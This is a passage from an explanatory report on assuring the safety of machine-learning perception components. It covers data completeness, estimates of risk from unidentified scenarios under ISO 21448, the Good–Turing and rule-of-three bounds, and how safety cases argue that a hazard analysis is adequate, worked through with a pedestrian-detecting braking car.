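Covering every combination creates the same conflict on a larger scale. Stefani and colleagues give every bin equal weight, so a team could put as much effort into testing an encounter that almost never happens as one that happens daily. They propose removing improbable combinations if the authority agrees, which makes testing more realistic but less complete.

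*Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, a doctoral proposal by Rabe published in 2026, adds a third property, sufficient support. A data set with a single image of a wheelchair user passes a simple completeness check for that condition, but one image is too few to train or test on. Rabe plans to link every scenario in the ODD to the images that show it. A program could then list the scenarios that have no images or too few, and report whether the distribution is biased. The proposed trials, on three public sets of driving images, had not yet taken place.

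The AMLAS process names four properties that data should have. For the pedestrian detector they mean roughly the following:

- **Relevance.** The images match the intended use. Pictures from a camera on a lamp post are less relevant than pictures from the height of a windscreen.
- **Completeness.** The images cover the measurable dimensions of the operating conditions, such as light, weather and distance.
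- **Accuracy.** The labels and measurements are right. A wheelchair user labelled as "other object" teaches the detector to ignore such people.
- **Balance.** The numbers of images with different features are suitable for the task, and the team can justify them.

A team can balance its data without matching real-world proportions. For example, it can deliberately include more wheelchair users than appear on the street, as long as it explains why and doesn't treat the overall score as a forecast of performance in use.

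### What MLEAP found

These properties are easy to define but hard to measure. MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) reports the most extensive trial of ways to measure them. It is the final report of a two-year project that Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). They tried the methods on three applications: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage on aircraft from images, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

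They identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness, drew on more than 80 references, and selected methods to try. They tested the methods first on small practice data sets, then on larger ones they knew well, and finally on the aviation applications.

None of the methods could isolate even a few of the factors, although ideally a method would measure each one separately. Most of the tools were designed for other purposes, so their results give little direct information about completeness or representativeness, and experts have to interpret them. The methods gave usable results for tables of numbers and for images, but not for speech. The MLEAP Consortium still considers the results encouraging and dismissed few methods outright, but it concludes that no single tool is enough for any particular problem.

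It recommends using the ODD to decide in advance which data to collect, then using the trained model's errors to find where the data need changing. If the pedestrian detector does badly on people who are partly hidden by parked cars, the team can collect more such images even if "partly hidden" was never a parameter. Such errors can reveal missing parameters, but only if the test images include some partly hidden people.

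### Looking for hazards in test images

A team can also start from a list of things that make images hard to interpret and check which of them its test data contain. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues created such a list in *CV-HAZOP* by applying the hazard and operability study to computer vision. They divided the path from the scene to the result into seven parts, including light sources, the air or other medium, objects, the camera's optics and its electronics. They described these parts with 52 parameters and paired each with 17 guide words, which gave 884 combinations. At least three analysts covered each part of the path, and the work took a year.

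For example, "light source, intensity, more" leads to overexposed objects, and "object, texture, no" leads to a surface on which a program can't find matching points. Some combinations made no sense, and others had several meanings. The resulting public list had 947 entries and had grown to 1,469 by 2019.

Zendel and colleagues then tested the list on stereo vision, in which a program calculates distances by comparing the images from two cameras. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant, 552 not applicable, and 106 impossible to decide from the images alone. They searched three widely used test sets for the 289:

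| Test set | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | 194 | 76 | 26% |

KITTI, a set of road scenes, has more than eight times as many image pairs as the newer Middlebury set but only a third more hazards. Adding more images of the same kind is an inefficient way to close gaps in coverage.

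To test whether the hazards cause errors, the experts marked where they appeared in the images and ran six stereo programs. On every test set, each program's error rate was higher in the marked areas than over the images as a whole, by a factor of between 1.05 and 2.23. Boxes of the same size in random places gave about the same error rates as whole images, so the size of the marked areas doesn't explain the difference. The KITTI results are less reliable because only 37 per cent of the pixels in its marked areas had a reference distance.

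This is good evidence that the entries on the list are real difficulties, which supports the list's correctness, but it doesn't test the list's completeness. Testing that would require looking at the places where the programs made large errors and counting how many have no matching entry.

Analysts could read the same general entry in quite different ways. In a follow-up, *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) addressed this by rewriting the relevant entries as 117 precise descriptions of what an image must show. They examined a larger group of test sets, including synthetic ones, and found 48 of the 117. Another 50 appeared in none of them. The missing cases include several that a car could meet on an ordinary drive: a cracked lens, different patterns of dirt on the two cameras, a cloud of pollen or leaves, and one camera that is slightly out of focus.

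The list is useful to the braking team because someone else wrote it, so it doesn't share all of the team's blind spots. However, it covers how light and cameras lose information. A wheelchair user in good light is clearly visible, and a detector that misses them does so because of its training. The list probably wouldn't prompt anyone to look for that gap.

### Which gaps in the data are dangerous?

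No data set contains everything, so a team has to decide which gaps to close first. Counting examples doesn't help much, since 50 images of wheelchair users and 50 images of orange cars look equally scarce.

Carter, Chan, Vinegar and Rupert propose a *data hazard analysis* in the Journal of System Safety's *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (2023). They start from the hazards already identified for the whole system and from the requirements on the data, and apply failure mode and effects analysis to the data set. Each row concerns an attribute of the data, where a part of the machine would normally be. The analyst asks what the model would do if the attribute were missing or wrong, and what harm could follow. For the braking car, three rows might be:

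| Missing from the training images | Likely effect on the detector | Possible hazard |
|---|---|---|
| People in wheelchairs | It misses them. | The car approaches a person with the brake off. |
| Long shadows in empty lanes | It reports a person who isn't there. | The car brakes hard with a lorry close behind. |
| Orange parked cars | Probably none. | None. |

The team would collect images of wheelchair users and shadows first, and could leave images of orange cars for later. If it can't get enough images, it can add another sensor or restrict where the car drives.

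Carter and colleagues illustrate such a table with entries from CV-HAZOP, and suggest adding the expected effect on the model and, where data allow, a probability. They offer the method for discussion, so there is no measurement yet of how many dangerous gaps it finds.

The middle column is the weak point, because engineers can only guess how a network will handle something absent from its training data. A network trained without images of wheelchair users might still recognise them well from their heads and shoulders. The team can check this by training a second detector on images without a certain attribute and measuring how the two detectors differ, but this takes time and requires some images with the attribute.

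### What EASA asks for

EASA's guidance on learned components is in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. It covers AI that assists people and AI that works alongside them under human oversight. Rabe counts 72 objectives in EASA's publications on the subject. For objective DM-08, Stefani and colleagues quote an expected means of compliance that requires the test data to cover the whole ODD with "the necessary level of completeness and representativeness".

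The guidance suggests dividing the parameter space into small blocks to see how densely the data fill it, but doesn't specify how to demonstrate enough coverage, so applicants have to propose and defend a measure. They also have to satisfy both parts of the phrase. For rare conditions, this will usually require either two test sets or one weighted set enriched with those conditions.

According to Stefani and colleagues, an earlier EASA study with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace divided the ODD into blocks and required enough examples in each. But the demonstration used only two parameters, mission pattern and type of surroundings, and people judged the result just by looking at a plot of the distribution.

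In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 for public consultation. It is EASA's first proposal for formal provisions on trustworthy AI in aviation. The notice doesn't bind applicants, and its text can change in response to comments.

A joint industry committee of SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, has been writing its own standard in parallel, ARP6983/ED-324, which sets out a process for developing and approving aviation products that use AI. In February 2023 it was a draft numbered AS6983. Kaakai and colleagues wrote their data categories to serve as reference terms for the standard, and noted that existing aviation standards had no process for developing and validating the ODD of a learned component or for verifying its coverage. Three years later, Stefani and colleagues still found no standardised engineering method for getting from a description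 of the ODD to evidence that the tests cover it.

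## Can the risk from situations nobody has identified be estimated?

A team can test a self-driving car in every condition on its list, and the car can still hit a pedestrian in a condition that nobody listed. The team can't describe such a condition in advance, but it can sometimes estimate how often new ones will appear. The basic idea is that if new conditions have kept appearing in recent driving, more will probably follow.

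### The four groups of scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise although nothing has broken, appeared in June 2022. It sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. For the braking car, the four groups could contain scenarios like these:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | A person in light clothing crosses at noon, and the car brakes. | A person crosses in a carnival costume, which nobody had thought of, and the car brakes. |
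| **Hazardous** | Low sun washes out the image, and the car brakes too late. | A person crosses in a wheelchair, which nobody had thought of, and the car doesn't brake. |

Developers can evaluate known hazardous scenarios one by one and change the design. For unknown hazardous scenarios, they need statistical testing to show "with sufficient confidence" that the residual risk meets an acceptance criterion. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) point out in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that the number of scenarios in a group does not measure the group's risk. For example, one unknown scenario that arises every week can be more dangerous than a thousand that each arise once a century.

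The standard on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) gives limited help with estimating this risk. In *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) counted 16 suggested methods for evaluating residual risk, but found no measure of how completely a set of scenarios covers the real world. They also reviewed 159 papers on generating test scenarios. None of the automated approaches covered everything that probably matters on a real road, such as snow, gravel, motorbikes and a broken bulb in a traffic light. The reviewers found these gaps by thinking of missing items themselves.

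They add that whether a situation is "known" depends on whose knowledge counts, since each manufacturer has its own database. Knowledge can also differ within one company. Uber's operator training covered jaywalkers, but the specification for its automated system did not.

Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, also find that the SOTIF standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", the term that separates hazardous scenarios from the rest. The standard promotes numerical acceptance criteria but doesn't require developers to quantify any risk. Developers who want to do so therefore have to choose a statistical method and defend it.

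### The Good–Turing estimate

One method for estimating this risk comes from codebreaking. I. J. Good and Alan Turing wanted to know how likely the next item was to be of a kind they had not seen before when they were attacking German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts.

The braking team could ask this about its test fleet. Whenever a car brakes without cause or fails to brake for a person, an engineer investigates and files the event under a type, such as "low sun" or "reflection in a shop window". After n events, let f₁ be the number of types that have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is:

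chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ f₁ / n

We can see why by setting aside one of the n events at random. If its type occurred only once, it would be new to someone who had seen only the other n − 1 events. This is true of f₁ of the n events, so the chance of setting aside a new one is exactly f₁/n. If all events are independent draws from the same source, the one set aside is statistically equivalent to the next one on the road, so f₁/n estimates the chance of a new type after n − 1 events, which is almost the same as the chance after n.

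If 1,000 events have been recorded and 12 types occurred only once, the estimated probability that the next event will be of a new type is 12/1,000, or 1.2 per cent, which is about one in 83.

Capture-recapture, which compared two contractors' lists, estimates how many hazards are missing. Good–Turing needs only one record and estimates the chance that the next event will be of a type not yet recorded. This estimate does not distinguish between a thousand unseen types that each account for one event in a million and a single unseen type that accounts for one in a thousand. It also gives no information about the harm a new type would involve, which could range from a slight tap on the brake to a death.

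A record of 1,000 events is rather small for this estimate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that, for the least favourable mix of types, the estimate's mean squared error is between 0.608/n and 0.617/n, where n is the number of events. At n = 1,000 this means a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points, twice the estimate. With only 12 types seen once, the error is probably smaller. If another 10 types occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation gives an error of about 0.6 percentage points. The true chance could then plausibly be from near zero to a little over 2 per cent.

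Very small chances are even harder to estimate. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator is consistent for every possible mix of types, so however much data the team collects, it has no general guarantee that the relative error of its estimate will be small. For example, the estimate is zero if every type in the record has occurred at least twice, even though a type that accounts for one event in 10,000 has a 90 per cent chance of being absent from the first 1,000.

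### What has to be true for the estimate to work

The events must be independent. If a test car spends a foggy morning on one street, it may record 40 events with the same cause. These increase n by 40 but add little chance of finding anything new, so the estimate comes out too low. Counting each drive once, however many events it produces, would help. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) deals with the same difficulty for a learned detector that uses lidar, a laser sensor. The conclusions it can draw about a condition depend on the number of independent recordings, and some results remain "not determined" until someone records more.

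The source of events must also stay the same. A summer's record from a dry city doesn't show how the system will perform in icy conditions, and new software can introduce failures that the old version didn't have.

The engineers also have to agree on what counts as a type of event. With broad categories such as "weather", "clothing" or "other", almost nothing will ever be new, but if they sort events by street, minute and coat colour, every event is its own type and the estimated chance that the next one will be of a new type is 100 per cent. A sensible level of detail might be one at which a new type would require a new safety measure, and the team should choose it before anyone counts.

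Even then, the estimate covers only recorded events. Suppose the detector misses a cyclist lying in the road and the driver brakes in time. If the fleet logs only automatic braking and collisions, it will not record this event. A whole class of failures could go unrecorded in this way and never contribute to f₁.

### Blind-spot mass

For Good–Turing, a type stops being new after one appearance. A learned component usually needs more than one example, and so Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, set a threshold τ. They define the blind-spot mass as the total probability of all states with fewer than τ examples in the data:

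B(τ) = sum of P(x) over all states x with N(x) < τ

Here P(x) is the probability of state x in use, and N(x) is the number of examples of x. At τ = 1, B is the probability of meeting a state with no examples, and its Good–Turing estimate is f₁/n.

Pal and colleagues applied this to models that recognise people's activities from motion sensors on the body. They took 1,533 five-second windows, recorded by two people, from the public dataset PAMAP2. Defining a state by activity alone gave 14 states, with an average of 110 windows each. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44 states, and adding the intensity of movement as well gave 78, with an average of 20 windows each. The blind-spot mass rose with each refinement, although the recordings were the same. Consecutive windows share half their data, so there were fewer than 1,533 independent observations.

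With a threshold of five, they found a blind-spot mass of about 95 per cent in two other datasets, one of 1,674 windows of wearable-sensor data from an industrial partner and one of 275 hospital admissions. They treat this agreement as evidence that such gaps are a general property of machine learning in use.

The agreement could easily be a coincidence, because the figure depends on how finely one divides the states. For the wearable sensors, Pal and colleagues used finer divisions of tilt and movement than before. For the hospital data, they used the first four digits of each patient's main diagnosis code. There are so many of these codes that few will have at least five patients among 275. The 95 per cent figure means that 261 of the 275 admissions had a code that appeared fewer than five times. If they had sorted the patients into ten broad illness groups, the figure would probably have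 been close to zero.

The braking team would have the same freedom. Its earlier table of weather, light and posture had 60 combinations, so 1,000 recorded pedestrians would average about 17 per combination. Splitting each combination into ten by clothing colour would reduce the average to fewer than two, and most of the probability would lie in combinations below the threshold.

Pal and colleagues present the measure as a Good–Turing method, but their results use observed frequencies as probabilities. A state that makes up 2 per cent of the data gets a probability of 2 per cent, and a state that never appears gets zero. This makes little difference at a threshold of five, because a Good–Turing version would also count the states seen exactly five times, which would add less than two percentage points to the hospital figure. But at a threshold of one, observed frequencies always give a blind-spot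 mass of zero. The published results therefore describe rarely seen states rather than unseen ones.

A model doesn't necessarily fail in states with few examples. Pal and colleagues split a model's accuracy into its accuracy in well-supported states and in the rest, weighted by how common each group is. The split limits overall accuracy only if something is known about accuracy in the poorly supported states, although they call the result a ceiling. For example, if 95 per cent of use falls in poorly supported states and the model is right 90 per cent of the time overall, it must be right at least 89 per cent of the time in those states. The measure is more useful for listing which states contribute most to the total, so that a team knows where to collect data next.

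### An upper bound on undiscovered defects

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, use f₁/n to help decide when software is ready for release. Here n is the number of times test users encountered a defect, and f₁ is the number of distinct defects encountered only once. If 2,000 encounters include 8 such defects, the bound is 8/2,000, or 0.4 per cent.

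They derive it by assuming that defects come from either a set of ordinary defects, each with its own probability, or a reservoir of endlessly many very improbable defects, none of which ever appears twice. The best fit to the data assigns every defect seen once to the reservoir, which gives the reservoir a probability of f₁/n. In reality, some of those defects are ordinary ones that happened to appear once, so f₁/n tends to overstate the chance of meeting something new. The earlier argument about setting one event aside also shows this overstatement, because f₁/n equals, on average, the chance of a new type after n − 1 events, which can't be lower than the chance after n.

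The bound f₁/n holds only on average. In one simulation with 20 equally common defects and 50 encounters, the bound averaged 8.1 per cent and the true chance averaged 7.7 per cent, but the bound was below the true value in 43 per cent of the simulated samples. A team has only one sample, so it needs a margin for sampling error before it can treat f₁/n as a limit. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas mention that published inequalities can supply this margin. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* gives such an inequality that holds for any mix of types.

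The paper describes the 0.4 per cent as a share of users, but the draws in its model are encounters with defects. If only one user in 50 meets any defect, roughly one in 12,500 would meet a new one. The paper's interpretation is therefore cautious, but it could mislead a team that compares the figure with a limit per user or per kilometre.

The method needs a record of every encounter, such as automatic crash reports. A public bug archive is unsuitable because people tend to report a defect only once, no matter how many users it affects, and because the archive combines reports from many versions of the software. A carmaker's file of customer complaints would probably have both problems.

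Repairs cause a problem that the paper doesn't fully solve. Some defects are hidden behind others. If a program crashes at the login screen, for instance, testers can't see what is wrong with the next screen. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that a hidden defect can't affect more users than reach it, so the bound already covers it. That works if the first defect is also undiscovered. But if testers found the first defect many times and engineers repaired it, it added nothing to f₁, and users can now reach whatever lay behind it. For example, a test car might hand control back to the driver whenever it rains. Once engineers fix this, the detector has to work in the rain for the first time, and the old record contains no failures from those conditions. The paper limits its estimate to the software as it stands, so the team would have to start a new count after such a repair.

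### What failure-free driving can show

A fleet may also drive for a long time without any hazardous event. If the chance of an event in each trial is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of no event in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the *rule of three*:

p ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 encounters with pedestrians and no misses, the 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate is about 0.1 per cent. If the true rate were higher than that, a run with no misses would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. The probability that the rate is below 0.1 per cent also depends on what the team had reason to believe beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95 per cent.

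This bound applies to the miss rate averaged over all encounters. If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, the 3,000 encounters include about three wheelchair users. The exact formula then gives an upper bound of 63 per cent on the miss rate for this group, so the clean record provides almost no evidence about how reliably the system detects them.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, apply the same reasoning to distance. Their example, from ISO 21448, is an emergency brake that may brake without cause and make the car behind run into it. If A is the highest acceptable rate of events per kilometre and α is the accepted chance of passing a system that is worse than this, the car must drive

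distance = −ln(α) / A

without an event. For α = 0.05, −ln(α) is 3.0, so this is the rule of three again. For α = 0.01 it is 4.6. The standard doesn't say which level of confidence to use.

If one event every 10 million km is acceptable, the test takes 30 million km. For severe events, the distance becomes impractical. To show that its cars cause at most one death per 500 million km, a company would have to drive them 1.5 billion km without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 50 km/h day and night would need 34 years, and any significant change to the software could make the earlier driving unrepresentative.

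A good system can also fail the test. A car with half the acceptable rate of events has only a 22 per cent chance of completing the distance without one. If an event does occur, the company can't keep driving until the average looks better, because this would give a bad system extra chances to pass by luck. It has to start a new test or use a method designed from the start to allow for repeated checks.

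The routes have to be representative too. A billion kilometres of motorway would include very few pedestrians.

### Counting something more common

The company can shorten the test by counting an event that happens more often than the harm itself. If one unintended braking in 100 leads to a collision, the company can accept 100 times as many brakings as collisions. In the example above, this reduces the test distance from 30 million km to 300,000 km. An annex to ISO 21448 includes a calculation of this kind.

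Putze and colleagues find several errors in the annex. Different hazardous behaviours can cause the same harm, but the annex doesn't add their rates together. If the car can cause a rear-end collision by braking hard or by swerving in front of someone, and each behaviour causes collisions at the full acceptable rate, the total is twice that rate. The "one in 100" can also depend on the car, since one that drives on motorways more will have a lorry behind it more often, but the annex treats the figure as a fixed fact about traffic.

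A better formula adds up the risk over every combination of triggering condition, hazardous behaviour and hazardous event. But it assumes harm arises only through combinations the team has identified, so it can bound the known risk but leaves out the unknown risk.

Betschinske and colleagues are more hopeful about *extreme value analysis*. Engineers measure how close each encounter came to a collision, fit a curve to the closest calls, and extrapolate to estimate how often collisions would occur. In earlier studies, the estimates were consistent with traffic statistics and required much less driving than a failure-free test would. However, they depended heavily on how the engineers measured closeness.

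The extrapolation works if crashes are more extreme versions of the near misses in the data. A system that brakes slightly late for everyone will produce many near misses, but one that detects pedestrians well and never detects wheelchair users may have an excellent record until it encounters one. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed several other ways to reduce the test distance required, including simulation and harder test routes, and concluded that none can fully replace driving on real roads.

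### Searching field data for triggering conditions

A team can search for unidentified situations as well as estimate how many it has missed. Most searches for triggering conditions start from a list. In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023) built a database from the categories in ISO 21448 and a British standard, then applied its entries to the emergency brake of a test robot. For example, the lidar could mistake heavy fog for an obstacle and make the robot brake unnecessarily. The database helps a team avoid overlooking known conditions, but it can't reveal any that are missing from it.

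At Bosch, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, started from a detector's mistakes instead. They used lidar recordings, mostly from European motorways, in which labels showed where the real objects were:

1. Two experts drew a network of the conditions they expected to cause missed objects, such as reflections or another vehicle blocking the view.
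2. A program used 80 per cent of the data to learn how likely a miss was under each combination of conditions.
3. It then searched the remaining data for results that were surprising given those probabilities. It flagged a scene if more than 5 per cent of the objects in it were surprising.
4. The experts examined the flagged scenes for conditions that the network lacked.
5. They added a candidate condition to the network and repeated the search. If the program flagged fewer scenes, the new condition helped to explain the misses.

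The program flagged about 3.7 per cent of the test scenes on average, few enough for people to review. The experts examined 62 scenes flagged for missed objects and identified possible new conditions in 33. They named traffic density and vehicle dimensions most often, and in five scenes they noticed cars loaded on a trailer. Adding traffic density to the network reduced the number of flagged scenes by about 25 per cent, so they accepted it. They rejected adding whether a vehicle was parked or moving because it increased the number by 29 per cent.

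The effect of traffic density is unsurprising, since most engineers would suspect that a crowded road is harder to interpret. The cars on a trailer are a better example of a condition that a standard list might omit, but Adee and colleagues couldn't test it because the data had no labels for it. They also couldn't settle whether city driving made a difference, because only 863 of about 200,000 data points came from cities.

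### What would an empty search prove?

Suppose the braking team repeats this search on new data and finds no new triggering condition. Adee and colleagues accept that their network might still be incomplete after many rounds. The rule of three can make this more precise. Let n be the number of independent scenes searched, and let d be the chance that the search would recognise a new condition in a scene that contained one. The 95 per cent upper bound on the share of scenes with an unrecognised condition is then about:

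3 / (n × d)

With 10,000 scenes, the bound is 0.06 per cent if d = 0.5 and 3 per cent if d = 0.01. If the search can't recognise the condition at all, there is no useful bound.

The value of d is hard to know because both the program and the experts have to succeed. In the Bosch trial, the experts found no explanation for 29 of the 62 scenes. Adee and colleagues classed these as acceptable random occurrences but don't claim that none of them contained a new condition.

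A team could estimate d by removing a known condition from the network and checking whether the search finds it again. Adee and colleagues did something similar with truncation, where part of an object is outside the sensor's view. The experts had expected truncation to cause misses, but removing it from the network increased the number of flagged scenes by only 0.45 per cent. Truncation may have little effect on this detector, or the search may be too insensitive to reveal that it was missing. Adee and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

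Even if d is high for known conditions, it may be lower for unknown ones. Experts find it easier to recognise a cause they have seen before, and the program can find only conditions that occur in the data. In the Bosch trial, the data for the two steps came from a random split of the same recordings, so any condition that did not occur on the recorded roads was missing from both parts.

More varied data would help, and ISO 21448 requires developers to set up monitoring that continues after release. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, are developing a way to convert recordings from production cars into scenario descriptions and estimate how often each scenario occurs. Their project doesn't cover how the cars would collect and transmit the data. Monitoring equipment can save a recording when an emergency system reacts or the driver unexpectedly takes over. If the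 car fails to detect a person who then gets out of the way, neither trigger occurs, and the car may keep no record of the scene.

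## How does a safety case argue that the analysis is good enough?

The braking car's safety case has to show that the team dealt with each hazard on its list and give reasons to believe that the list is good enough. Nobody can prove that a hazard list is absolutely complete, so safety cases support the second claim indirectly, usually with evidence about how the team worked, who was on it and how hard people tried to find fault with the result.

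### Six claims about a hazard analysis

The consultancy Adelard wrote out an argument of this kind for Dstl, the research laboratory of the British Ministry of Defence. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) produced templates for the safety cases of autonomous systems with learned components. The hazard analysis template makes three claims about what goes into the analysis and three about what comes out:

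| Claim | Example for the braking car | Suggested evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **In:** the risk criteria are adequate. | The team has decided how often a missed pedestrian would be tolerable. | Approved tables of likelihood and severity |
| **In:** the process is appropriate. | The team chose methods that suit a learned detector and checked its simulator. | Verified checklists, the methods' track record, reviews of the simulation |
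| **In:** the people are qualified and experienced. | The team includes safety engineers, drivers and specialists in this type of network. | Qualifications, experience, training |
| **Out:** the analysis identifies all relevant scenarios. | The list includes hard braking in an empty lane. | Minutes of reviews, simulation results, incident reports, analysis of the ODD |
| **Out:** it identifies all credible causes. | The list includes low sun and a loose camera cable. | Much the same, plus an analysis of causes and consequences |
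| **Out:** it identifies all potential controls. | The team considered adding radar and lowering the speed. | Minutes, feasibility reviews, experience in service |

Risk criteria are hard to set for machine-learning systems. Only some of a detector's errors are dangerous, so a tolerable rate of dangerous failures doesn't directly give a tolerable error rate. Defence criteria also distinguish people involved in an activity from bystanders, and this distinction is less clear when a machine has no operator.

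Bloomfield and colleagues suggest assessing the scenarios by checking first whether the ODD is complete and then whether the analysis covers the hazards within it. Because of the word "credible", a team can leave out very unusual causes if it justifies doing so. The one mechanical check on the controls is whether someone has looked for a control for every identified cause. That check doesn't reveal controls that introduce new failures, so the template lists these as a separate concern.

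### Does a sound method in good hands give a complete list?

Bloomfield and colleagues argue explicitly that a hazard analysis can count as complete and valid if suitably qualified and experienced people followed appropriate methods. The argument therefore depends mostly on claims about inputs, and much of the evidence for the outputs also concerns people and methods. For example, minutes of a review meeting show that qualified people discussed the list of hazards, but not that the list is complete.

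The inference isn't deductively valid. Both premises were true of the two contractors in the British defence competition, yet each missed a simple hazard that the other had listed.

A safety case could argue from experience. If qualified HAZOP teams had found at least 90 per cent of the hazards in dozens of similar systems, the method and the team's competence would support a claim that a new analysis had found about the same share. Nobody has such a record for systems with learned components.

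Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for more rigorous safety cases, suggest a way to weigh evidence of this kind. They ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. With e for the evidence and c for the claim, one common measure is:

weight = (P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

The result is close to zero when the evidence would be about equally likely either way, and negative when it counts against the claim.

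Let c be the claim that the braking car's hazard list is complete, and let e be the fact that a qualified team followed a recognised method. Most incomplete lists also come from qualified teams using recognised methods. If the probability of e is 0.95 when c is true and 0.90 when c is false, the weight of e is the difference divided by the sum, 0.05 / 1.85, or about 0.03, so e hardly supports c.

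Now suppose that a second team analyses the car independently and finds nothing new. If the probability of this result is 0.95 when the list is complete and 0.40 when it isn't, the result has a weight of 0.41. But if the second team has the same training and blind spots as the first, the probability of finding nothing new when the list is incomplete might rise to 0.80, which would reduce the weight to 0.09. These probabilities are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer rough grades such as "low" and "high" to numbers. Even so, the calculation shows why a second team with a different background adds more support than further proof of the first team's qualifications.

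The Adelard template's own table of possible defeaters includes "Completeness of analysis is difficult to justify", and the suggested remedies are a broader range of qualified people and more simulation. Adding people strengthens a premise that was already true, so it helps only if they know different things. Another row of the table lists the difficulty of finding qualified people. Simulation can produce a failure that nobody predicted, but only among the objects and conditions that someone put into the simulator.

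Bloomfield and colleagues concede that the completeness of a qualitative analysis is generally hard to demonstrate, and say that the team should show it used all reasonable means to achieve completeness. The six claims can give quite good support to the conclusion that the team did this, but a team that uses all reasonable means can still miss a hazard.

### Arguing hazard by hazard

Gleirscher and Carlan (2017), in *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases*, build the argument from the results of the analysis and not from the analysts' credentials. They complain that safety cases often cite large bundles of analysis as a single piece of evidence, so that a reader can't trace how a particular hazard led to a particular change in the design. Their pattern has three modules:

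- The main module divides the claim that the system is safe into the hazardous events and failure modes that the team found.
- The causal module follows the reasoning of the method that the team used. It goes through the minimal cut sets of a fault tree, the failure modes of an FMEA or the unsafe control actions of an STPA.
- The countermeasure module argues, for each of these, that the team identified the right requirements, changed the design to meet them and verified the change.

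The example is the door control of a train. One hazard is that the train departs with open doors, and one cut set for this hazard combines a faulty optical encoder with faulty infrared sensors. The argument goes from this cut set to a revised design with more robust sensors, and then to the evidence for the requirement, the new design and its verification.

A reviewer can pick any cut set and follow it in this way, which makes errors in the reasoning easier to find. This does not help the reviewer find omissions, because a cause missing from the fault tree has no branch in the argument. Gleirscher and Carlan leave the adequacy of the evidence out of their scope. For simplicity, they also leave out common-cause failures, such as heavy rain that blinds the camera and the radar together.

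In a course trial of an early version of the pattern, 18 master's students analysed three systems in groups of three. Four of the six groups could use the pattern directly to turn their analyses into an argument. This suggests that the pattern is reasonably usable, but the trial didn't test whether it helped anyone notice a missing hazard.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, make a quantitative argument. They find hazards with HAZOP and use a fault tree to divide the tolerable risk among the system's parts, which gives a limit on how often the learned component may misclassify a random input. They then estimate the actual rate from how often different inputs occur in use and how robust the network is around each one. Their case studies include simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground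 vehicle.

A numerical limit is easier to check than a requirement to be "adequately safe". But the calculated risk doesn't include hazards that the HAZOP missed, so it can look precise and still be much too low.

### Looking for reasons to doubt

Many safety cases use the argument that a system is safe because the team has controlled every hazard on its list. Bloomfield and Rushby want this step to be a valid deduction, which requires two further claims that they call *side claims*. The first is that the list contains every hazard, and the second is that controlling the hazards one at a time also controls them together. The second claim can fail, as it did with Uber's one-second braking pause, which reduced needless hard braking but made the car more dangerous to pedestrians.

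Writing down the side claims shows reviewers what to question, although it doesn't make the claims true. If the team has no evidence for a side claim yet, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the team's software display a placeholder for the missing evidence so that nobody forgets it.

They also want teams to search for defeaters as systematically as they search for hazards. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds, which could look like this for the braking car:

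- A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. For example, the car hit a dummy during a test.
- An *undermining* defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. For example, the equipment that measured distances on the track was out of adjustment.
- An *undercutting* defeater is a gap in the inference. The evidence may be sound, but the claim doesn't follow from it.

Usage varies, and Bloomfield and Rushby also count inadequate evidence as undercutting. One of their techniques for finding defeaters is the *countercase*, a complete argument that the system is unsafe. People building a safety case tend to notice mainly what supports it, and writing a countercase counteracts this.

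For each defeater, the team can show that the objection is mistaken, change the system or the argument so that the objection no longer applies, or accept it as a *residual doubt*. Bloomfield and Rushby require that no remaining credible doubt would change the conclusion, and that the team has made a conscious decision about every doubt it leaves open. They add that a case does not meet this standard when there may be doubts that nobody knows about.

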